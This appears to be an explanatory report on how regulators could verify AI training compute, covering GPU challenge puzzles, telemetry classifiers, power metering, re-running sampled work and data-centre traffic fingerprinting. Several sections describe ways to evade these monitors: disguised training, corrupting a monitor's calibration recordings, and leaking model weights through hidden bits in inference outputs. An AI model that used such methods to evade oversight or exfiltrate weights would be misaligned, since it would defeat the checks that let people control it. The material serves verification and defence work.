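The team ran the tests on Nvidia's T4 and H100 GPUs while language models answered questions on the same GPU. The models slowed puzzle solving, and larger models generally slowed it more. Solving a hash puzzle depends on luck, so solution times vary widely even on an idle GPU, and the challenger needs many samples. Delay puzzles gave much more consistent times.

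The memory test produced the clearest result. The researchers stored a 60 GB block on an H100, and the answer took more than 350 milliseconds longer when they moved the block to the host computer's memory. Running a model with 72 billion parameters forced part of the block off the GPU, which caused a detectable delay. But a standard H100 has 80 GB of memory, so the block leaves only 20 GB for legitimate work. The test would therefore be better for checking that a supposedly idle GPU isn't running a large model than for metering a GPU in normal use. The drawback of the puzzles is that running them continuously uses power and slows the user's own work.

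Monfared and colleagues present these measurements as indicators rather than proof that a GPU ran a job correctly. They don't set a threshold for suspicious delays or estimate how often the tests would raise false alarms or miss real use, so a regulator couldn't yet base a penalty on them. A slow answer also shows only that another job was competing for the GPU. In the experiments, the other jobs were language models answering questions, but a training run or a 3D renderer could also cause a delay.

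A large developer might evade the puzzles by keeping a few GPUs idle to answer on behalf of busy ones. Monfared and colleagues describe a way to detect when a different type of GPU has answered, but acknowledge that an identical GPU could answer instead. A verifier could challenge every GPU at once if it knew how many there were.

### D-PIN: testing claimed capacity with random tasks

Challenge tasks are better suited to catching exaggeration. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) describes a metering system for D-PIN, a network that sells computing from machines in scattered locations, including office buildings. Owners earn more if they claim more capacity, so the system has to detect those who overstate it.

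D-PIN rates each chip by its arithmetic speed, memory size, memory bandwidth, connections to other chips and energy efficiency, with an H100 rated 1. It reduces the rating of a group of chips to allow for slow connections, overheating and faults. The billing unit is this reduced rating multiplied by the hours of use. It resembles the benchmark-based units of some render farms, but it can change while the machine is running.

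Each site must also pass regular tests. Every five minutes it multiplies matrices, every hour it classifies images, and every day it trains a small model built like a language model for ten steps. The network sets the details of each test less than a second before sending it, and the site must return the correct result before a deadline.

Li and colleagues specify matrices with 4,096 rows and columns for these tests. Multiplying two of them takes about 1.4 × 10^11 operations, which an H100 could do in 0.14 milliseconds at its peak rate. That is much less than many network delays, and a chip ten times slower would need only another 1.3 milliseconds. To distinguish the two chips over a network, a test would have to include many multiplications.

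The tests don't have to catch every false claim as long as cheating doesn't pay. Li and colleagues express this as a condition:

chance of a test × chance that it detects the lie × penalty ≥ extra income from the lie

In their example, a site has a capacity of 59.5 units and earns 1.5 yuan per unit per hour. If it overstates its capacity by 20%, it gains about 430 yuan a day. Suppose a test detects the lie 90% of the time and the penalty is expulsion from the network, which costs the site 880,000 yuan in lost income. Lying is then unprofitable if the site has about a 0.05% chance of being tested each day. If the penalty is only 10,000 yuan, the daily chance has to be about 5%, and if it is 1,000 yuan, about 48%.

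The condition doesn't cover sites that claim too little, because they only lose income. A site with eight H100s that declared six would pass every test for six. In a regulatory scheme, a developer could underreport in the same way and use the other two for undeclared training. The tests would be more useful against a developer that exaggerated, since a company that claimed to have trained a model on 100,000 GPUs could be required to show that it had them.

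D-PIN also limits an owner's total billing to the site's capacity multiplied by the time, however finely the owner divides the machines among customers. Chip-hours limit training compute in the same way. Li and colleagues apply this limit to the first month at a site in Shanghai. A capacity of 59.5 units for 720 hours gives a maximum of about 42,800 unit-hours. At the site's average utilisation of 78%, the expected total is about 33,400, close to the 33,000 that the site billed.

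The match shows that the site's figures are consistent with each other, but not that they are true, because the capacity, utilisation and bill all come from the network's own records. The capacity figure is also uncertain because about a third of it comes from chips that D-PIN had not yet benchmarked and had instead rated from their specifications. The two methods can give very different ratings. For AMD's MI300X, the specifications give 1.55, while D-PIN's published rating, which it says is based on its own measurements, is 0.89.

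### What the computation was for

D-PIN deliberately measures a customer's computing use and output, such as the amount of text a model generates, in different units. Li and colleagues argue that a unit of computing has to mean the same thing for every job, or a scheduler couldn't compare different machines. A good general-purpose meter therefore leaves out the information a regulator would need to recognise training.

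S-FaaS offers a partial remedy through an optional receipt, which confirms that a particular function turned a particular input into a particular output and can include the resource reading. The receipt identifies the function by a fingerprint of its code, so a verifier with the code could confirm which program used the time. For AI training, such a receipt could show that a chip had run a training program rather than a renderer.

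Even that might not show whether a declaration is correct, because exploratory research, which the European Commission leaves out of the total, may use the same code as the main run. Whether a data experiment counts can also depend on whether the developer keeps its results, and the developer may not decide that until weeks after the meter has stopped.

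## Telling training from rendering by telemetry: a 2026 experiment

The bill for a rented GPU server doesn't show what the customer used it for. But the chips automatically measure their power draw, temperature and memory use, which vary with the job. A cloud provider could use this telemetry to classify a customer's workload without seeing any code or data.

In 2026, Rahman and Tajdari tested whether telemetry can distinguish training from rendering, running training, rendering and other jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU. Their software labelled 98.2% of the samples correctly. How useful a label is to a verifier depends on how common training is among the monitored jobs and whether the developer is trying to hide the training.

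### Nine readings, once a second

Rahman and Tajdari collected nine readings every second through NVML, Nvidia's standard monitoring software. Every Nvidia GPU since the Pascal generation provides them, and collecting them does not measurably slow the job.

| Reading | What it reflects |
|---|---|
| GPU utilisation | Share of the time that any program was running on the chip |
| Memory utilisation | Share of the time that the chip was reading or writing its memory |
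| Memory used | How much data the job keeps on the chip |
| Power draw | How hard the circuits are working |
| Temperature | Recent power draw and the quality of the cooling |
| Core clock | Speed of the chip's processing units |
| Memory clock | Speed of its memory |
| Data sent | Traffic from the GPU to the rest of the computer |
| Data received | Traffic in the other direction |

The first reading, *AIMeter* (2025) explains, is the percentage of time in which at least one program was running. It is easy to confuse with utilisation in the hardware-based formula, which is the share of its peak arithmetic rate that the chip achieves. A GPU that ran a trivial program continuously would show 100%, even if it did almost no arithmetic.

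### Why training leaves a pattern

Training repeats three phases. The forward pass produces the model's prediction, the backward pass calculates the adjustments, and the optimiser update applies them. Running a finished model, called inference, needs only the forward pass. The backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass, so Rahman and Tajdari argue that training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. A developer can't remove this difference and still train the model.

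However, the nine readings don't include the number of tokens. A GPU running inference quickly can draw as much power as one training slowly, so the monitor also needs to track how the readings change over time.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) recorded these changes by clamping a probe around the power cable of an Nvidia H200 and measuring the current 10 million times a second. Training was easiest to recognise from a brief dip in power at every optimiser update. The dip probably occurs because memory speed limits this phase, which leaves the arithmetic units with less to do.

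One reading a second is too slow to follow cycles that last a fraction of a second. Rahman and Tajdari therefore divided their data into windows, usually of 30 seconds, and calculated 166 statistics for each, including averages, how much each measurement fluctuates, whether its pattern repeats, and how quickly memory use grows. A random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, learned from labelled examples to recognise training.

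The version Rahman and Tajdari propose for practical use first separates AI from other work, such as rendering, and then separates training from inference. The second step ignores absolute power and memory levels, which differ between GPUs and models.

In a separate test, Rahman and Tajdari checked whether a simpler rule, based only on the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic, could identify training. They ran AI models without training them in 286 configurations on an H100. In 101 configurations (35%), the ratio was within the range for training, so the rule would have raised a false alarm.

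### What the experiment included

The experiment consisted of 1,404 runs and took about 117 GPU-hours.

| Type of run | Number of runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 |
| Training disguised as something else | 421 |
| Inference | 352 |
| Scientific computing | 65 |
| Rendering or video processing | 36 |
| Cryptocurrency mining | 36 |
| Idle GPU | 34 |
| Other | 14 |

These numbers add up, but the paper gives three different totals for distinct workloads. One passage gives 162. Another lists 93 training workloads, 40 for inference and 19 that don't involve AI, which makes 152. A table has the same figures for training and inference but only 16 for the rest, which makes 149. The discrepancy doesn't affect the error rates, which come from the recorded windows, but it leaves some doubt about how varied the non-AI jobs were.

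The 36 rendering and video runs, some of them in Blender, made up 6.7% of the 537 runs that weren't training. Rahman and Tajdari don't give a separate error rate for them. If every run had supplied the same number of windows, the false-positive rate for rendering and video could be anywhere from zero to 46%, given the overall rate of 3.06%. The experiment shows that the classifier can separate training from a mixture of other jobs, but a render farm would need to test it on many more scenes and renderers.

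### Error rates

Rahman and Tajdari repeatedly trained the classifier on some runs and tested it on the others. The main results cover 26,496 windows of 30 seconds, including some from disguised runs.

| Measure | Result | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.2% | Share of all windows that the classifier labelled correctly |
| Precision | 97.4% | Share of its "training" labels that were correct |
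| Recall | 98.9% | Share of training windows that it found |
| False-positive rate | 3.06% | Share of other windows that it labelled as training |

The classifier may have seen another run of the same program, which would make the test easier. When Rahman and Tajdari left out every run of one undisguised workload at a time, its accuracy averaged 97.6%.

The paper also reports that the classifier was 100% accurate on new, undisguised runs. This is hard to reconcile with the 3.06% false-positive rate. Only training runs were disguised, so every false positive came from an undisguised job. The 3.06% rate is the safer figure for estimating how many innocent customers a monitor would flag.

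### How many alerts would be correct

Precision depends on how common training is among the jobs. The published error rates imply that about 54% of the test windows came from training. A render farm that rents out a few GPU servers would probably have a far smaller share of training.

Suppose a provider monitors 10,000 jobs, 1% of which are training, and runs the classifier once on each. The classifier would detect 98.9% of the 100 training jobs, or about 99. It would also flag 3.06% of the 9,900 other jobs, or about 303. Only 99 of the 402 alerts, about one in four, would be correct.

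| Share of jobs that are training | Correct alerts per 10,000 jobs | False alerts per 10,000 jobs | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54%, as in the experiment | 5,341 | 141 | 97% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |

If 1% of jobs are training, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1% for half of the alerts to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten. The provider can reduce false positives by raising the probability threshold for an alert, but the classifier would then miss more training. The lack of an alert is much stronger evidence. Of the 9,598 jobs the classifier didn't flag, about one would be training, provided nobody was disguising it.

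The calculation applies the error rates to whole jobs, but Rahman and Tajdari measured them for 30-second windows. An hour-long rendering job contains 120 such windows. If each had an independent 3.06% chance of a false alert, about 98% of these jobs would trigger at least one. A provider would do better to wait for several alerts. The monitor tested on an H200 in Kimpson's *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) raises an alarm only after it flags three of five consecutive windows.

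Waiting helps if the errors are scattered, but some jobs may resemble training from start to finish. Kimpson tried a classifier that Gargiulo and Kulp had trained to resist disguises. Reading prompts is an ordinary part of inference, but the classifier labelled every window in which a language model was doing this as training, so collecting more windows wouldn't have corrected the error. Kimpson used a small model and different recording settings, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. Rahman and Tajdari didn't test inference for many simultaneous users, which is a large part of the work in real AI data centres.

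A provider could reduce false alerts by checking its billing records first. Few customers use the 2.81 million H100-hours that a 16-bit training run of 10^25 FLOP needs. A student who adapts a small model on one GPU would correctly trigger an alert, but a regulator enforcing the EU threshold would have no interest in it.

### New hardware and larger clusters

A regulator would not want to train a new classifier for every type of GPU. Rahman and Tajdari trained theirs on eight of the nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth. It was 100% accurate on eight of the models. For Nvidia's B200, the paper gives an accuracy of 99.4% in the text and 99.8% in a table.

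These results are better than the 98.2% for the whole experiment, probably because the same programs ran on several GPUs, so a classifier tested on a new GPU may already have been trained on data from the same software. A classifier trained on only one type of GPU did worse. Its accuracy was consistently above 90% when the training and test GPUs were both data-centre models, but often fell below 50% when Rahman and Tajdari trained it on a consumer card and tested it on a data-centre one.

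The largest machines in the experiment had eight GPUs, while Meta used up to 16,384 for Llama 3.1 405B. Rahman and Tajdari expect large runs to be easy to recognise because their GPUs must exchange so much data. Their results support this, since the classifier detected at least 99.6% of disguised training on multiple GPUs. They attribute that partly to traffic over NVLink, a direct connection between GPUs. But none of the nine readings measures NVLink traffic, so the classifier may have responded to some indirect effect.

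The runs were also short, averaging about five GPU-minutes each, so the experiment didn't include the failures, restarts and pauses of a run that lasts for months. Rahman and Tajdari tested only Nvidia GPUs released since 2020, but Google and Amazon, among others, also use chips of their own design.

### When the developer hides training

Rahman and Tajdari created 20 families of disguised training over five rounds and improved the classifier after each round. Once trained on examples of a disguise, the classifier detected every run that used it. To test the classifier on unfamiliar disguises, they left one family at a time out of its training data.

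The classifier detected an average of 95.2% across the 18 families that didn't use knowledge of how it worked, though it detected only 59% of one of them. In the other two families, the developer knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked, and detection fell to 43% and 87%. Including them lowers the average to 92.2%. Gargiulo and Kulp quote this average as 98.2%, but that is the accuracy for the whole experiment.

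Averaging over disguises probably overstates the chance of catching a determined developer, which would choose the disguise that worked best. However, four types of disguise in Gargiulo and Kulp's experiment slowed training by between 28% and 69%. A developer that lost half its speed would need twice as many chip-hours for the same run, and the extra hours would appear in the cloud provider's billing records.

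All these results assume that the readings are genuine, which a verifier can't take for granted when the developer owns the machines. An external meter is one way to check them. Rahman and Tajdari connected a desktop computer to a smart plug and compared its readings with the GPU's own power figures. In ordinary jobs, the two rose together almost watt for watt. During some disguised jobs, the rest of the computer used 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific jobs. The plug's readings included this extra consumption, but the GPU's telemetry didn't.

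### More detailed measurements

Some monitoring systems collect far more detail. Wave, which Xu, Gong and colleagues presented in 2026, uses Nsight Compute, an Nvidia tool that reads performance counters for each small program that runs on a GPU. According to Rahman and Tajdari, Wave identifies types of inference with 87% to 93% accuracy but adds 1,200% to 5,300% to the running time, so a one-hour job would take 13 to 54 hours.

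The team's code repository, sept-usc's *Wave*, uses the counters for a different purpose, which is to check during inference whether a model is larger or smaller than its stated size. The researchers tested it on three types of GPU. Model size is one of the figures in the parameter-based formula, so a reliable check would give a verifier information that the nine basic readings can't. The overhead rules out continuous monitoring of a large training run, but one of Wave's tests needs only two generated tokens, so a verifier might be able to use it to inspect a finished model briefly.

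An external probe also provides more detail, without slowing the job. Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 five-second recordings of ordinary workloads and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Their tests covered 17 language models, and each test used a model left out of the classifier's training data. The classifier detected at least 99% of runs disguised in three unfamiliar ways and 48% to 88% of runs disguised in a fourth. Adding a check for the dip during the optimiser update raised the last figure to at least 98%. The operator can't forge these readings in software, but the verifier needs physical access to the machines, and the experiment used only one GPU.

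Kimpson used the same kind of probe in a monitor that learns the work the operator has declared, rather than what training looks like, and raises an alarm for anything else. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared inference and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But more than eight of those hours were idle time, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms on a busy GPU. The monitor also raised the alarm for almost all undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. It would probably do the same for an undeclared rendering job on a GPU declared to be running inference.

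### From a label to a number of operations

Even a perfect classifier would show only whether the GPU was training in each window. Combined with chip-hours, this could lower the upper limit on a developer's training compute. Suppose a customer used 9.6 million H100-hours, enough for 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. If training occupied only a quarter of that time, the limit would fall to 8.5 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold. But the classifier wouldn't show which format the chips used, and in 8-bit arithmetic the limit would be 1.7 × 10^25.

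Power readings would still leave the actual number of operations unknown. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured the energy per operation on an Nvidia A100 and found that it ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, depending mainly on the number format. One kilowatt-hour could represent anything from 1.8 × 10^17 to 4.6 × 10^18 operations. The lowest energy figure comes from multiplying zeros, so useful work would probably use more energy per operation. Within 16-bit arithmetic alone, the range was about twofold. The paper also showed that hidden work equal to 41% of the chip's capacity could leave the total energy use looking normal.

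Other counters on the chip come closer to measuring arithmetic. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, estimate utilisation from the core clock and the activity of the units that multiply matrices. In controlled tests, the corrected estimate was within two percentage points of the figure calculated from the software. Across 608 real training jobs, the correlation between the two was 0.78. Some of the disagreement came from the software, and the comparison exposed two errors in how it counted operations. This kind of estimate doesn't rely on the developer's stated model size, so it could provide the independent check on utilisation that chip-hours lack. Rahman and Tajdari's nine readings don't include the activity counter, and a verifier would need protection against tampering here too.

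None of these readings shows which model the GPUs are working on, so two groups labelled "training" could be working on one large model or on two small ones. The label also doesn't match the European Commission's definition of training compute. A classifier would correctly label work on auxiliary models as training, but the Commission doesn't count that work towards the total. The total does include generating private synthetic data, which a classifier would correctly label as inference.

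## Accounting for every chip-hour in a data centre

A developer can declare one training run accurately and leave out another. To support the claim that no other large run took place, a verifier has to measure chip use across the whole data centre, subtract the declared uses it has checked, and examine what remains. Baker and colleagues call this compute accounting.

A managed render farm can do the same for a single job. In the earlier example of 240 frames at 18 minutes each, rendering accounts for 72 machine-hours. If the farm billed 76, a minute of scene loading per frame would account for the other four. An auditor could also ask the farm to re-render ten frames, which would take three machine-hours. If a tenth of the job's frames needed much less time than the farm had billed, the ten would have about a 65% chance of including at least one such frame.

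An AI data centre is harder to account for than a render farm because a training run produces one model instead of hundreds of separate images, the developer wants to keep its code and data secret, and an outsider doesn't know how long the work should have taken.

### How small the remainder has to be

Suppose a data centre runs 100,000 H100s for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the chips perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. The table shows how much computation the chips could perform in an unexplained share of those chip-hours.

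| Unexplained share | Chip-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation | FLOP at the 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.16 million | 3.1 × 10^24 | 7.7 × 10^24 |
| 3% | 6.48 million | 9.2 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 5% | 10.8 million | 1.5 × 10^25 | 3.8 × 10^25 |

At 40% utilisation, a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP takes 7.0 million chip-hours, so the verifier can rule it out only if the remainder is below about 3.3%. A developer might run the hidden job more efficiently than its declared work, which would lower the limit to 2.2% at 60% utilisation and 1.3% at the theoretical 16-bit peak.

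These limits apply to a single 90-day period, but a developer could save a half-trained model and continue training it in the next. A developer that hid 1% of the chip-hours in every period would reach 10^25 FLOP in less than ten months. The verifier therefore has to add up the remainders from successive periods and from all the developer's data centres. A small data centre is much easier to clear, because with 10,000 chips the same hidden run would take a third of the 90-day total.

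### Three ways to explain the hours

An appendix to Baker and colleagues' study describes three ways to compare a data centre's total use with the declarations. All three rely on sensors outside the chips, such as electricity meters, because the developer's software can't alter their readings.

| Option | What the verifier measures | How much the declared work explains | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
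| A | Active chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation) | The developer used its chips efficiently |
| B | Operations, estimated from readings such as power | Declared operations × an allowance for repeated calculations | The readings reveal the number of operations |
| C | Active chip-hours | Hours in which the readings match the pattern expected of the declared work | Other work can't imitate the pattern |

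Options A and C need a count of active chip-hours, which is fairly easy to obtain. Baker and colleagues suggest putting a meter on the power supply to each server and protecting it with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. Inspectors would also look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

One meter for the whole building would be cheaper but much less informative. An H100 and its share of the server draw about 1 kW, and cooling adds about 60%, according to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026). The example data centre would therefore use about 160 MW. If hot weather raised cooling from 60% to 65% of the servers' power, consumption would rise by 5 MW, about what another 3,100 chips would use. A hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would need about 3,250 chips for the 90 days, so a verifier could easily mistake its power use for extra cooling in hot weather.

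Option A resembles checking a bill, and its weak point is that the verifier has to assume a utilisation rate. Suppose a developer declares a run of 10^26 FLOP, which took 70 million chip-hours at 40% utilisation. If the verifier assumes 50%, it expects the run to take only 56 million, and an honest developer can't account for the other 14 million, or 6.5% of the data centre's total. The opposite mistake is more dangerous. If the verifier assumes 40% and the developer secretly achieves 50%, the developer has 14 million chip-hours to spare, enough to perform another 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP without leaving any chip-hours unaccounted for.

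Baker and colleagues would assume a high utilisation so that a developer gains nothing by exceeding expectations. To avoid accusing honest developers, the verifier could base the figure on similar training runs or help the developer reach it. But the estimate would have to be very precise. If the whole data centre trained declared models at 40%, an assumption above about 41.3% would push the remainder over the 3.3% limit. Meta's utilisation for Llama 3.1 405B varied from 38% to 43% within one project.

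Option B measures energy instead of estimating utilisation. The verifier uses the measurement to estimate how many operations the chips performed, then compares this with the declared number, allowing for recomputation. The method suits inference best because inference normally repeats no calculations. In training with full recomputation, a verifier who didn't allow for it would be unable to explain a quarter of the operations.

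The larger problem is that an operation doesn't have a fixed energy cost. Kimpson and colleagues worked out how much hidden computation even a perfect power meter could miss:

hidden operations ≤ [(highest − lowest energy per declared operation) × declared operations + spare overhead energy] ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

A dishonest developer does its declared work as efficiently as possible. The verifier has to allow for the same work having been done less efficiently, so the developer can use the difference in resources for hidden work. It can also save energy on overheads such as fans and use that energy for hidden work.

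The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free, but a chip can do more operations in that time by using lower-precision arithmetic. If an A100 needs half the period for declared 16-bit work, it can use the other half for 8-bit work, which runs twice as fast. It could then do as many hidden operations as it could have done in 16-bit arithmetic over the whole period.

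Using measurements from A100s, Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity in the declared format. The figure fell to 5.9% in their most restricted case, in which the verifier re-ran the declared work at a known clock speed and voltage. If 5.9% also held for the 100,000 H100s, the hidden work could reach 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP. This calculation assumes that every condition favours the developer, so the true figure may be lower. Even so, power metering is far from able to rule out a run of 10^25 FLOP in a data centre of this size.

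Under option C, a verifier checks whether each hour looks like the declared work. The verifier could use this alongside option A, since a developer that found a more efficient way to train might also change its pattern of power use. The main risk Baker and colleagues identify is that a developer could complete a job in fewer chip-hours while preserving its usual pattern.

Kimpson's H200 monitor is a small test of this idea, and it exposed another weakness. The monitor learns from one set of recordings and uses a second set to determine how unusual a reading must be to raise an alarm. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of recordings in the second set, the monitor missed every part of a training run that shared the GPU with declared inference, and showed no sign of a fault. It still recognised ordinary training, so a simple test with a known training job would not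 have revealed the problem.

The verifier therefore has to watch the operator make the recordings on several different days. In another of Kimpson's checks, a short recording from one day caused false alarms in 29% of readings from the same kind of work on other days. The experiment used one GPU and a model with 168 million parameters. A data centre that serves many models would need recordings of every kind of work it declares.

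### Re-running a sample of the declared work

Subtracting the declared uses makes sense only if they are genuine. To check this, Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier re-run randomly chosen parts of the declared work. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model, called checkpoints. The verifier could start from one checkpoint, repeat the declared steps with the declared data, and see whether the result matches the next checkpoint. For inference, it could re-run the model on a random sample of users' prompts.

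The same approach works for jobs unrelated to AI. A verifier could repeat part of a physics simulation between two saved states, or re-analyse a few of the drugs on a long list of candidates. Rendering is particularly well suited because each frame can be calculated separately. A managed farm also already has the scene file, so the customer doesn't have to reveal anything new to the farm.

Sampling keeps the cost down. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the formula:

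chance of finding at least one false item = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of items that are false and n is the number of checks. If 300 random items all pass, the verifier can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are false, however large the data centre is. To apply this to chip-hours, the verifier should choose jobs in proportion to the hours they claim, or a few large false claims could go undetected. Since up to 1% of the hours could still be false, the 3.3% allowance leaves about 2.3% for unexplained hours.

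If each item is ten minutes of training on 10,000 chips, re-running 300 of them takes 500,000 chip-hours, or 0.23% of the data centre's total. A verifier with 1,000 chips of its own could do this in about three weeks.

The formula assumes that every check of a false item exposes it, which is doubtful when the developer writes the code. A program could pretend to train while copying in values the developer prepared earlier. Baker and colleagues would make this harder by requiring random starting values and a random order for the training data. They note that researchers have done only limited experiments on these defences. A random order also doesn't work when a model generates its own training data as it learns, as in some reinforcement learning.

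To hide chip-hours spent on something else, the developer could also exaggerate how much computation a genuine job needed. It could declare the same job twice, add calculations to the submitted code that the chips never performed, or declare inference whose answers could be predicted with less computation. Baker and colleagues suggest searching for duplicate jobs, inspecting the code for useless calculations, and checking intermediate results as well as final ones. They consider the useless calculations the hardest of these to detect.

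A managed render farm can settle such doubts by timing a second render. A verifier could also time a sample of training, but would need similar chips connected in the same way, and confidence that the developer hadn't deliberately slowed the code down.

### Receipts for computation

If each chip kept a trustworthy record of its work, the verifier wouldn't have to infer operations from power or time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing every AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can read the data and instructions going in and out. This "guarantee processor" would issue signed records of the chip's work.

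A receipt would record how much computation went into a result, such as a partly trained section of a model. When a chip passed the result on, the receipt would go with it, and the next chip's processor would add that chip's computation. Suppose three groups of chips contribute 2, 3 and 4 × 10^24 FLOP to a model. Their processors could combine the receipts into a total of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, then issue another receipt showing the verifier that the total was below a threshold of 10^25, without revealing the code, the data or the exact figure.

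To show that no other large run took place, the developer would collect receipts for every job in the data centre and show that they accounted for its full capacity. Guarantee processors could also confirm that a chip was switched off or idle. A render farm could use the same system to prove that its GPUs had done no AI work that month.

The receipts would have to link each operation to the right result so that the system doesn't count earlier work twice when two chips build on it. A developer could also hide computation in material it presented as ordinary training data. Petrie and colleagues think this problem is probably solvable. They are confident that some version of the whole system is feasible, but warn that early versions may have weaker security or support only simple rules. The enclosures and processors are still a proposal, and chips already in use would not have them.

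### Recording a data centre's traffic

Two designs from 2026 could work with existing chips. They record the data that enters and leaves a group of machines, instead of monitoring each chip, so that the developer has to explain the traffic later.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, propose placing a device on every connection between a data centre and the outside world. It would work as follows:

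1. The device removes places where the developer could hide a message, such as unused fields in the data packets and variations in their timing.
2. It calculates a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes.
3. The verifier receives the hashes, while the developer keeps the data.
4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The developer must supply the matching data to a secure facility, which re-runs the declared work and checks that it produces the same output.

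The developer can't rewrite its records afterwards, because the new version wouldn't match the hashes. The device is meant to stop the developer from getting the results of training out of the data centre, but it doesn't directly detect training inside.

At present, a developer might still leak a trained model by hiding data in its answers, because inference can produce slightly different outputs on different runs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way. In the worst case, 200,000 busy GPUs could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model, somewhat larger than Llama 3.1 405B, in less than three days. Inference that gives exactly the same result every time would prevent most of this leakage.

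*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* describes a related design in which the verifier measures the gap directly, by checking how well a permitted computation predicts each token that leaves the machines. Better predictions leave less room for hidden data.

Confidentiality depends on the verifier receiving nothing except hashes. In the Oxford design, a passive splitter in the optical fibre gives the developer a copy of everything the device sends, so the developer can check for leaks. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so possible tokens and find the one that matched, so Cankaya and colleagues recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time.

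The team estimates that a year of outgoing data from a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would fill 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million of hard drives. That is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre, and the team considers the estimate pessimistic because compression and better packaging could greatly reduce the volume. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a few engineers for several months. Stock exchanges already use network taps, and researchers have built equipment that cleans traffic at high speed, but the complete device exists only as a design. The team's software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second.

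In MIRI's system overview, Cankaya, the Oxford paper's first author, proposes putting the secure facility inside the data centre so that confidential data never leaves, even in encrypted form. The facility would contain at least three independent computer systems, one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All of them would receive the same data and re-run the same work, and nothing would leave the facility unless their results agreed. If they did, the output could be just the hashes that the systems had checked.

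Cankaya's target is for the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The overview also describes zero-knowledge proofs, which prove mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing its data. They would remove the need for the secure room but are still slow. In one test, proving a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model took 803 seconds on an A100.

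Both designs suit inference better than training. A few hundred chips can answer users' questions as a self-contained group, with little data entering or leaving it. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange huge amounts of data, so the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one group or tap the much faster links inside it. Engineers are still studying whether they can do this at a realistic cost.

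Cankaya argues that checking only a total, such as a model's training compute, would not be enough for a treaty between rival states because it reveals little about what the AI is for. Checking compliance with the EU threshold is a narrower problem, since the law uses that total. Re-running recorded work could help here by showing how efficiently the chips did the declared work, which is the figure missing from option A. Researchers have yet to publish results on this use.

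### Chips outside the declared data centres

A developer could also train the hidden model at undeclared sites. Baker and colleagues treat finding these sites as a separate task, for which they suggest intelligence gathering and whistleblower reports.

Parshall examines whether electricity records could help. MIRI has drafted a treaty that would let owners keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. A site with 16 H100s uses about 26 kW with cooling, as much as 20 American homes. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 90 days would need about 200 such sites, and more because slow connections between them would reduce their efficiency.

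A site with its own electricity meter would stand out because it would run day and night. In a sample of 796 larger buildings, only six had an average load above 90% of their peak in a typical month. Electricity companies have already found hidden users of about this size. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from different parts of its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing power. Parshall estimates that these sites used 20 to 40 kW each. BC Hydro cut theft by more than 80%.

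A developer could instead hide its chips behind the meter of a factory or another large customer. Electricity data could then only narrow the search, and inspectors would have to visit the possible sites. In many of Parshall's scenarios for the United States, the number of visits is similar to the roughly 30,000 workplace safety inspections the federal regulator carries out each year. The analysis doesn't cover sites that generate their own power off the grid.
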